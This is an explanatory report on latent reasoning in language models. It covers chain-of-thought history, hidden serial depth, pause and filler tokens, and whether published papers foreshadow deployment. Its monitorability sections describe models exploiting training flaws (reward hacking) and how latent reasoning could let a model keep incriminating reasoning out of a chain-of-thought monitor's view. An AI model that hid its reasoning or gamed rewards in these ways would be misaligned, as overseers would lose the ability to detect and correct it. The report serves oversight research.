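# Published research on latent reasoning as an early sign of its use in deployed AI models

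## Readable reasoning, latent reasoning and what an early sign is

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model does in its internal vectors (lists of numbers) without writing it out as text. Most commercial "reasoning" models instead write a chain of thought (CoT), which is intermediate text that the model generates and uses while working towards an answer. People can read a chain of thought directly, unlike the vectors, and AI companies use it to catch models misbehaving.

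For this reason, people who forecast AI development have followed research papers on latent reasoning, and some have treated them as an early warning that commercial models would soon reason in a form people can't read. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built part of its GPT-6 Astra model with a latent reasoning technique. How useful the papers are as a warning depends on how often a published technique ends up in a product, how long that takes, and how often a technique reaches a product with no paper before it.

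### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes how a transformer processes a token. The model first turns the token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes it. The model uses the final vector to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. Generating the next token takes another forward pass, with the lengthened text as input.

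Each layer also uses a mechanism called attention to draw in information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text. Information can therefore move forward through the text and up through the layers, but not back down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) built their argument on this fact in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint statement by researchers from several laboratories. In a 60-layer model, layers 1 to 59 cannot use a result computed at layer 60. However long the prompt, the model gets only 60 layers' worth of successive steps. That is enough for many questions, but not for a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

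A model can get round the limit by writing text. If it writes down an intermediate result, the next forward pass receives that result at layer 1 and can use every layer again. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to writing out one's working on a hard maths problem. The model can do this thousands of times, and most of the recent progress in reasoning has come from letting it do so.

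The drawback is that a token carries very little information. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, put it at about 15 bits, roughly a choice among 33,000 options. An internal vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each holds 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as much. These are capacities, which a model may not use fully. Still, the gap explains much of engineers' interest in latent reasoning. Each time a model writes a token, it discards most of what it has just computed, and later passes can recover only part of it, through attention.

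### The published forms of latent reasoning

Researchers have published three main ways to give a model more computation without more readable text.

- **Extra tokens without content.** A pause token is a special added token, used in training, that gives the model extra computation before it answers. A filler token is a meaningless token, such as a dot, placed where reasoning text would otherwise stand.
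- **Vectors fed back along the sequence.** The model skips the choice of a word and takes its own final vector as the next input. Such a vector is a continuous thought, and the best-known example is Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in December 2024.
- **Layers repeated in depth.** The model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces each token. This is recurrent depth, and a model built this way is also called a looped transformer.

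Zhu and colleagues write the difference between a chain of thought and a continuous thought as a pair of equations. In slightly simplified form, a model that reasons in text computes

next token = Decode(Transform(current vector, stored context)),

and a model that reasons in continuous thoughts computes

next vector = Transform(current vector, stored context).

The only change is that the "Decode" step, where a person could have read the reasoning, is missing. Neuralese is an informal name for extended reasoning that is unreadable in this way.

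### Hidden serial depth

These techniques differ a good deal in how much reasoning they could conceal. The usual measure is hidden serial depth, the number of computation steps a model can do in sequence before it must write something readable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) formally defines this measure under the name "opaque serial depth". The definition treats the whole computation as one large circuit and takes the length of the longest path that passes through no point a person can interpret, such as a written token.

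Take a model with 60 layers and count in layers. The table compares five ways of running it.

| How the model runs | Longest chain of steps in all | Longest chain with nothing readable in it |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, then the answer | 60 | 60 |
| 100 passes, each ending in a written token | 6,000 | 60 |
| 99 filler tokens, then the answer | 60 | 60 |
| 100 written tokens, with the 60 layers run twice for each | 12,000 | 120 |
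| 100 passes, each handing its vector to the next, then the answer | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The chain of thought in the second row makes the computation a hundred times longer but doesn't lengthen the hidden part. Filler tokens add no depth. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result, and the extra computation runs in parallel. Recurrent depth multiplies the hidden part by the number of loops, and continuous thoughts multiply it by the number of thoughts in a row, which can be very large.

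An ordinary model with 120 layers would also score 120. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to show why looped models are hard to separate from ordinary ones. A looped transformer may be no deeper than models already in use, or far deeper, and the label "looped" does not show which. Responding to the more alarmed readings, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, makes the related point that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and does not in itself suppress written reasoning.

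Layers are a loose unit, since designers disagree about what counts as one, so both groups count elementary operations instead. For a standard transformer Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the internal vector, S the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations and the model has a depth of 4,920. Running the layers twice gives 9,840. A hundred continuous thoughts in a row give 492,000. For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought above 17,000, and little growth in depth over recent years.

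Researchers disagree about how much hidden depth is too much. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through readable words. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute objects that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low, and says the circuit complexity experts he has asked agree. Both views appear in the September 2026 post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, which also repeats Roger's estimate that one forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes about 400 serial operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count differently and get an upper bound of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined, which is a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size. A threshold set with one counting method is therefore of little use with another, and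 it is safer to compare ratios between models counted in the same way.

Hidden serial depth describes what an architecture permits, and a model may use much less. It also depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned its meaning from human-made material, even if later training has turned the chain of thought into gibberish. They chose this rule so that a company could work out a model's depth before training it. Under this rule, a low depth does not guarantee that anyone can follow the chain of thought.

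### Why overseers want text they can read

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect properties of a model's behaviour, here mainly by reading its chain of thought. The main reference on the subject is a statement that Korbak and colleagues published in July 2025. Its signatories included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and independent safety groups such as Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research. They signed as individuals, but staff of competing companies rarely put their names to a shared worry about how their own products might develop.

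They proposed that an automated monitor read the chain of thought and flag suspicious passages, so the developer could block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. They noted that models caught exploiting flaws in their training had often written explicitly that they were doing so, with phrases like "Let's hack".

Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The first is necessity, because a model has to write out some of its reasoning when a task takes more serial steps than one forward pass allows. The second is propensity, because models tend to reason in text even when they don't need to. Only necessity offers any protection against a model that hides its reasoning when it can, and only if the number of serial steps the model can do without text is small compared with what dangerous tasks require. Even then, Korbak and colleagues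 conceded that a chain of thought could contain harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stayed in the vectors, and that some harmful acts may need little reasoning.

They also called the opportunity fragile and listed four ways to lose it. Three concerned training: more reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers whether or not the reasoning is legible; direct pressure on the chain of thought to look a certain way; and indirect pressure to do so. The fourth was new architectures. They wrote that researchers had recently explored designs that let a model do more serial reasoning in a continuous latent space, and cited the Coconut paper and a February 2025 paper on recurrent depth. Such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts", and the safety advantage of the chain of thought would then be lost. The authors asked developers to weigh this before going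 ahead with such an architecture, and to explain the decision in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) if they deployed the model.

This is a clear case of published research serving as a warning, though a cautious one. The authors said what would follow if developers adopted latent reasoning, but gave no date or probability for that adoption.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), and they still disagreed about whether latent-reasoning architectures will take over. Jordan Taylor, the first author, and colleagues consider the chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal now available. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI researchers found that some architectural changes improve reasoning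 without a chain of thought. They expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, for several reasons of which architecture is only one.

### What makes a paper a lead signal

A lead signal is an observable event that tends to come before another event and so helps to forecast it. For example, a rise in building permits tends to come before a rise in construction. Here the signal is the first public paper on a technique, and the event to forecast is the technique's first known use in a deployed model. Each technique has four possible outcomes.

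| | Deployment follows | No deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Public paper** | The signal was right | False alarm, or too early to tell |
| **No public paper** | Missed: the technique arrives unannounced | Nothing to see |

A paper helps a forecaster only if published techniques reach products more often than unpublished ones do. A forecaster can't establish this from the top left cell alone, even if it contains several products that had a paper before them.

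As an invented example, suppose researchers develop 100 techniques, publish 40 and keep 60 private. If 4 of the published techniques and 6 of the private ones reach a product, the rate is 10% for both groups, so publication doesn't help predict which techniques will be used, even though a paper preceded four of the products. If only 1 of the 60 private techniques reaches a product, a published technique is six times as likely to be used as a private one, but nine in ten papers are still false alarms.

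Outsiders can fill in only part of this table. They can easily count papers on latent reasoning. The surveys by Zhu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues each catalogue a large and growing family of methods, far more than the few leading laboratories could put into products. Deployments are harder to see because companies seldom disclose the architecture of their best models. Hashim notes that the first report about Astra rested on an anonymous source. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be deployments that nobody outside the companies has noticed. Outsiders can see almost nothing of the bottom right cell, which holds ideas that someone tried in private and dropped.

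Who wrote the paper also matters. A paper from the deploying laboratory itself shows that it has people working on the technique and code that runs, which is the most direct evidence an outsider is likely to get. It can still mislead, since a company has less to lose by publishing methods it does not plan to use. A rival's paper is mainly evidence about the rival's interests. For other companies, it shows that the technique works at some scale, and perhaps that a competitor may adopt it sooner. A university paper usually shows feasibility in a small model and reveals nothing about any company's plans, though every company can read it. Neither of the two papers that Korbak and colleagues cited came from OpenAI. The one on Coconut came from Meta, and the one on recurrent depth came mainly from academic researchers.

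This report counts a technique as deployed when a developer offers a model that uses it to people outside the company for general use, whether in a product, through a programming interface or as a download. Weights that researchers release to accompany a paper do not count, and neither do models that only the company's own staff can use. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) also distinguishes deployed models from internal prototypes, but proposes that companies report on both, so that public understanding of how architecture affects monitorability can keep pace with research on new designs. The wider scope is better for that purpose, but this report dates the step from paper to product by public release because that is the only point outsiders can observe regularly. The release may come months after a company first relied on the technique.

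The technique must also be active in the version customers use. If a model can loop its layers twenty times but runs them only once for customers, the company has not deployed recurrent depth. If a company has neither confirmed nor denied a press report of deployment, the deployment counts as reported, not established.

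## Written chain of thought, from the first papers to OpenAI's o1

Written chain of thought is the only reasoning technique that has gone from research paper to standard product. Researchers at Google and MIT described it at the end of 2021. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent commercial model trained heavily to use it, and by early 2025 several rivals had similar models.

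Anyone with access to a language model can get it to reason in writing with the right prompt, and the prompt reached users almost at once. Making a model good at long reasoning takes reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), so only a developer with a good deal of computing power can do it. That training took about two and a half years to reach a product.

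### Reasoning on request

The first papers tried to get around the limit on how much a model can calculate in a single forward pass. GPT-3, for example, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had the model write its intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". They taught it addition with examples that spell out the schoolbook method. For 29 + 57, the model would write that 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0; so the answer is 86. They also had the model work through Python programs by writing out the value of every variable after each line. The best scratchpad version of a 137-billion-parameter model predicted the output correctly for 26.6% of the test programs, against 10.3% for the best version that answered directly. The method needed plenty of examples, though. With only 374 training problems, the scratchpad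 version scored 5.1%, half the score of the direct version.

The universal transformer, a 2018 design and a forerunner of today's looped models, gives a model more computation by repeating its layers a variable number of times. Nye and colleagues knew of this design but preferred the scratchpad because it worked with existing models without changes to their architecture. They also expected text to limit errors. Choosing a token rounds an intermediate result to a definite symbol, so small inaccuracies are less likely to build up from step to step than in a chain of vectors, which has no such rounding.

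In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google Research showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models could do much the same without extra training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, a few sentences of reasoning and the answer, and the model imitated the pattern on a new question. This raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gain appeared only in large models. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, because small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

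Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. LaMDA's largest version solved 6.5% of the problems with an ordinary prompt and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It solved 6.1% when prompted to write the reasoning after the answer, and 6.4% when prompted to write a row of dots instead of the reasoning. The model therefore seemed to be using its written reasoning to reach its answers, at least on these problems.

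*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough to make a model produce a chain of thought, even without worked examples.

Chain-of-thought prompting could be used with deployed models practically as soon as it was published. Wei and colleagues tested some models that OpenAI already offered through its API, including a version of GPT-3 whose score on GSM8K rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. Customers who read the paper could copy the prompt the same day without waiting for a company to adopt the method, so there was no later deployment to forecast.

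### Training a model on its own reasoning

When a model is asked to reason, its earlier training limits how well it can do so. Nye and colleagues had already proposed, as future work, improving this reasoning with reinforcement learning that would reward a model for correct answers, with a smaller reward the more scratchpad it used. Apart from the penalty on length, this is close to the method that later made reasoning models possible.

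A group at Stanford and Google built a simple version within months. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, published in March 2022, started with a model called GPT-J, a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers but no reasoning. They then ran a loop:

1. The model writes out reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. For the questions it gets wrong, it tries again with the correct answer as a hint.
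3. The researchers keep only the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and remove the hints.
4. They train the original model on what they kept, and start again with the improved version.

Nobody has to check the reasoning itself, which makes the loop cheap. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that it approximates reinforcement learning. The quantity to increase is

J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)],

where yᵢ is the correct answer to question i and ŷᵢ is the answer the model reaches after writing some reasoning. The term 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over all the reasoning the model might have written. J is thus the number of questions the model can expect to get right. In the formula for improving J, wrong attempts count for nothing, and each correct attempt makes the model more likely to produce that reasoning again. Throwing away the failures and training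 on the rest has roughly the same effect.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 72.5% with the method. The same model scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, and a version of GPT-3 about 30 times its size scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, GPT-J scored 3.1% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 10.7% with the method.

That last figure would not have alarmed anyone in 2022, when PaLM was scoring 56.9% on the same problems with prompting alone. The comparison favors PaLM, which was 90 times larger, but nobody had published a test of the loop on a model of that size. The method also had a known weakness: models sometimes reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, and the loop then trains them on that reasoning. This is especially likely on multiple-choice questions, where a guess among five options is right 20% of the time.

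### What OpenAI published in 2023, and what it didn't

OpenAI took up this weakness in May 2023 in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared two ways of training a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's work. An outcome-supervised reward model is trained only on whether the final answer is correct, while a process-supervised one is trained on a label for each step. To train the process-supervised model, the team hired people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral.

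The process-supervised model scores a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%. If one of those steps is at 10% instead, the score falls to about 6%. Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and used the reward model to pick one. With process supervision, the chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of a 500-problem subset of MATH, a set of competition problems. On recent school and competition exams in maths and science, the process-supervised model's choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model's.

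The model that wrote the solutions never learned from these grades. Lightman and colleagues called training it with reinforcement learning "a natural next step" and said they had left this out intentionally. In hindsight, this is the most informative sentence in the paper, because it showed that a leading laboratory had a strong base model, a large stock of graded reasoning and a clear idea of what to do with them. But most machine learning papers name a next step, and most of those steps lead to no product, so a reader in 2023 had little reason to single this one out.

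OpenAI was further along than the paper suggested. In September 2026 its chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that a project called RLSlow had produced, in mid-2023, the first results that made the team confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He recalls that he and a colleague spent that night at the office, taking in the fact that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime and wondering how to alert people to its significance.

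OpenAI's researchers had found that a large pretrained model could learn to form its own long chains of thought, and that more training would probably make it much better at this. None of the published papers had established this, and OpenAI did not tell the public for about 14 months. Other laboratories could read about each of the methods involved, but they had to guess whether combining them would be worth the cost.

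Pachocki gave this account three years after the event, and he is a senior figure with an interest in how people tell the story. He also describes confidence that the method would scale, at a point when there was no finished model. The 14 months therefore include development work, and an outsider can't tell how much of that time, if any, the company spent holding back a result it could have announced.

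### What outsiders inferred before the release

Some of OpenAI's work on reasoning became known before the release of o1. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built poker and Diplomacy programs that plan ahead, announced that he was joining OpenAI to make such methods general. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI researchers were excited about a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") because it could solve grade-school maths problems. In July 2024 Reuters described a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, and one of its sources likened the method to STaR.

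By then, two months before the release, a careful reader could have identified the company, the kind of product and the closest published paper, but not the release date or which of several plausible methods OpenAI was using. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specialises in this kind of training, guessed in November 2023 that Q* combined a search through many lines of reasoning with process reward models, the kind of grader that Lightman and colleagues had just described. This was a sensible reading of what OpenAI had published, but rivals later got similar results without either component.

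The general idea was no secret. *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3*, a forum comment from after the release, describes seeing people discuss reinforcement learning on chains of thought "countless times in 2022-2023". The comment asks why progress was nonetheless so slow, and considers whether the method needed some clever trick, nobody could afford it, or OpenAI was busy with other things. Pachocki's later account only weakly supports part of the last explanation, since OpenAI was working on the method throughout 2023. It fits better with a long stretch of engineering between the first good result and a usable model.

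### The release of o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, in ChatGPT the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the model's abilities to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that taught it to "think productively using its chain of thought". The company reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on Codeforces programming contests and placed among the top 500 US students on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Math Olympiad.

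On the first day, customers got o1-preview instead of that model. It ranked only in the 62nd percentile on Codeforces, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter report on the launch. Its release date is still the right one for measuring the lag, because o1-preview was a product in general use and it used the technique.

OpenAI published no paper on the training, and outsiders disagreed about how it worked. In the week after the launch, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University reported that observers thought the model had learned from human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. *o1 a technical primer* concluded, partly from the wording of the announcement, that reinforcement learning had taught the model to search for solutions within its own chain of thought, with no separate search program. In his slides *Thoughts on reasoning*, Lambert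 had also come to favor a simple explanation, that OpenAI had used a lot of reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check, and probably no process reward models. He added that replications of o1 were "coming fast".

### DeepSeek-R1 and the speed of imitation

The best-known replication came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It put a preview on its chat site on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview, and released the full model, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. It published the weights and a paper explaining the training.

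The method resembles STaR on a far larger scale. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem, and a program checks each answer and gives it a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. (A second reward, for correct formatting, is left aside here.) The training then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

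Training makes that solution more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions and 4 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets A ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one gets A ≈ −0.58. STaR discards wrong solutions, but this method also learns from them and gives a rare success on a hard problem more weight than a routine success on an easy one.

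DeepSeek first applied this to a base model, without any examples of human reasoning. The result, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME during training, and its chains of thought grew longer without anyone asking for length. They also became hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore started the final model, R1, on a small set of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, against 79.2% for o1 in DeepSeek's comparison. DeepSeek also reported trying process reward models and dropping them.

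R1 shows that the simple method works and that matching o1 required no secret technique, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI used the same method. The ideas had been in print since 2022, but there was no public evidence that they would work at scale until OpenAI released o1 as a product.

Other companies soon followed. Alibaba released a preview of its QwQ reasoning model in November 2024, and Google released Gemini Flash Thinking in December. Raschka observed in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that xAI and Anthropic had added "thinking" buttons to their chatbots by spring 2025. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes a massive step in language model performance during this period to reasoning models and the extra computation they use when answering. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its API and marked o1 as deprecated.

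A company starting from nothing would need longer than two to four months. DeepSeek had published its group-comparison method in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning, so it had a working version before o1 existed. It finished a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. The technique was also easy to add to existing systems because it needs no new architecture. OpenAI made o1 by further training a model it already had. The Decoder (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, names GPT-4o as the basis of o1 and its successor o3. A rival copying a new architecture, by contrast, might have to train a model from the beginning.

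The release dates also understate OpenAI's lead. R1 came out four months after o1-preview but about a year and a half after the RLSlow results. For most of that time rivals had only rumours about the work, and they closed much of the gap within months of seeing o1-preview.

### How long the lag was

The time from paper to product depends heavily on the choice of paper. The table gives the number of calendar months from each paper to the release of o1-preview in September 2024.

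| Starting point | What it established | Months to o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpads, December 2021 | Models calculate better when they write out the steps | 33 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 | Large models can reason in writing without extra training | 32 |
| STaR, March 2022 | A model can improve by training on its own successful reasoning | 30 |
| *Let's Verify Step by Step*, May 2023 | Grading each step picks out better solutions | 16 |
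| RLSlow, mid-2023 (unpublished) | OpenAI is confident that the training will scale | About 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | A full public account of training that matches o1 | −4 |

The lag would be about seven years if counted from a 2017 paper by Wang Ling and others, which Wei and colleagues credit with the idea of solving maths problems through written reasoning.

For o1, STaR is the most defensible starting point. It is the first of these papers in which a model learns from its own reasoning based on whether the answer was right, and Zelikman and colleagues themselves drew the connection to reinforcement learning. Counting from STaR gives a lag of 30 months. By Pachocki's account, OpenAI had results it believed in after about 15 months, and customers had a model about 14 months later.

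*Let's Verify Step by Step* came from OpenAI itself, much closer to the release of o1, and correctly indicated that the company was working hard on reasoning. But the paper was about process supervision, and it pointed readers such as Lambert towards that method, though it is doubtful whether o1 used it at all.

All of these starting points are also chosen in hindsight. In 2022 STaR was one of many papers on getting language models to reason. It reported a modest result on a small model, and nothing in it marked it as the precursor to a product. If the technique is defined broadly, as written reasoning, o1 counts as a success for published research as a lead signal, with more than two years' warning. It counts as a miss if the technique is defined narrowly, as large-scale reinforcement learning that produces long chains of thought, because the first full account of that appeared four months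 after the product.

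## Pause tokens and filler tokens

Reasoning models such as o1 get extra computation by writing text. Researchers have also tried giving models extra tokens that carry no content, either pause tokens added in training or ordinary filler such as dots. The pause-token papers discussed here report no product that uses the technique. Filler tokens did not help the commercial models that researchers tested in 2023, but several later models answer better with them, apparently without being trained to.

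### How an empty token can help

Each layer of a transformer processes all the positions in a prompt at the same time. A 20-token prompt gives each layer 20 vectors, and adding ten dots at the end raises the number to 30. The dots add no information, but the vectors at their positions can hold whatever the model computes there, and the model can use them at the answer position through attention.

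*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) studies a puzzle called 3SUM that suits this arrangement well. The model gets a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries, so that 7 + 3 counts as 0. For the four inputs 05, 75, 22 and 13, six dots are enough, one for each pair.

| Dot | Pair | Sum | Third input needed | In the list? |
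|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 70 | 30 | No |
| 2 | A + C | 27 | 83 | No |
| 3 | A + D | 18 | 92 | No |
| 4 | B + C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

One layer can compute all six sums at once, and the next can compare each sum with the inputs. The answer position then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. Twelve inputs make 66 pairs and need far more dots, but the work still takes the same three stages. The output shows only a row of dots and the word "True", so a reader can't see the sums or comparisons.

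Dots are much less useful when each step needs the result of the one before, as in following five cups through a long series of shuffles, because they add no serial depth. Pfau and colleagues formalize this limit using a class of problems called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in this class. Adding dots doesn't change that, even if their number grows as a power of the input's length, but a long enough chain of thought lets the transformer solve problems outside the class. They list composing permutations, which is what following the cups requires, among the problems that a transformer still can't solve with dots.

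### Training a model to pause

The main paper on pause tokens is *Think before you speak*, published in October 2023 by Goyal, Ji and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Google. They trained models of 1 billion and 130 million parameters from scratch on 200 billion tokens of web text. During this pretraining they inserted pause tokens at random, equal to 10% of the sequence length, and did not train the models to predict them. They then fine-tuned the models on nine separate tasks, with 10 or 50 pause tokens after each question, and ignored the output until the last pause.

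They also trained a version with no pauses and one with pauses only in fine-tuning. The table shows the larger model's percentage scores on seven of the tasks, using the better of the two pause counts.

| Task | No pauses | Pauses in fine-tuning only | Pauses in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
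| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Web Questions (recalling facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

The remaining two tasks showed gains of less than two points. The gain in maths was one point, about the size of the variation between runs. This pattern makes sense if pauses add parallel work, because a search through a passage for an answer is easier to split into parts than most maths problems are. The smaller model improved on six of the nine tasks, but not on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the capacity to use the extra positions.

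Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave mild gains on about five tasks and worsened results on some others. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining gives a model a strong tendency to answer quickly. If so, a company would have to decide to use pause tokens before pretraining, the most expensive stage. The researchers call this expense the method's most important limitation. The decision would also be hard to reverse, because the model trained with pauses in both stages did much worse when it had to answer without them.

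### Why dots were hard to learn

Pfau and colleagues at New York University trained a much smaller model than Goyal's group, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on 10 million 3SUM puzzles. With six inputs, the model could learn the puzzle with or without dots. With 12 inputs, it scored 100% with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing. The version without dots was trained for five times as many passes through the data.

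"Let's Think Dot by Dot" tested whether the model used the dots for computation by freezing the trained model and retraining only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

The model learned this when half of its training examples had dots in the middle and the other half spelled out the pair sums in a fixed order, much like the table above. The spelled-out examples showed the model a calculation that it could spread over the dots. When every training example had dots, accuracy on 14-input puzzles stayed at about 71%, no better than with no dots.

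Pfau and colleagues also tried a more natural chain of thought, which checks one digit first and pursues only the triples that still look promising. In eight of nine runs, training on it taught the model nothing it could use with dots. Each step in such reasoning depends on the result of the previous one, as in most reasoning that people write down, so ordinary text seemed to be poor training for hidden computation. The researchers thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that larger ones might if their training text contained enough parallel reasoning.

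### Filler tokens in commercial models

Early tests on commercial models were discouraging. In the 2022 chain-of-thought paper, a row of dots did not help Google's LaMDA. Kshitij Sachan, at Redwood Research, reported in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 didn't benefit either.

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, reported contrary results in posts from late 2025 and 2026. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) says he found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all did better with filler when they had to answer without a chain of thought. On questions that link three facts, counting through 300 tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

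Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem helped. Repetition adds positions, as dots do, but it also lets the model reread the question. A model processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, so the first words of a prompt can't take account of the last ones, but every word in a second copy can draw on the whole question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repetition at Google Research in early 2025 on seven popular models. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at giving the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods did not help. A gain from repetition is therefore weak evidence that a model can compute on empty tokens.

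*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports the broadest test of filler, covering 13 models. The test gave each model ten solved examples and used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The table shows the percent accuracy of six of the models without and with the filler.

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
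| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most, from 61.7% to 91.7% in arithmetic. However, its API does not let users insert filler directly into its answers, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have distorted the figure. The same warning applies to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 scored above 98% on both tasks without filler, so it had almost no room to improve.

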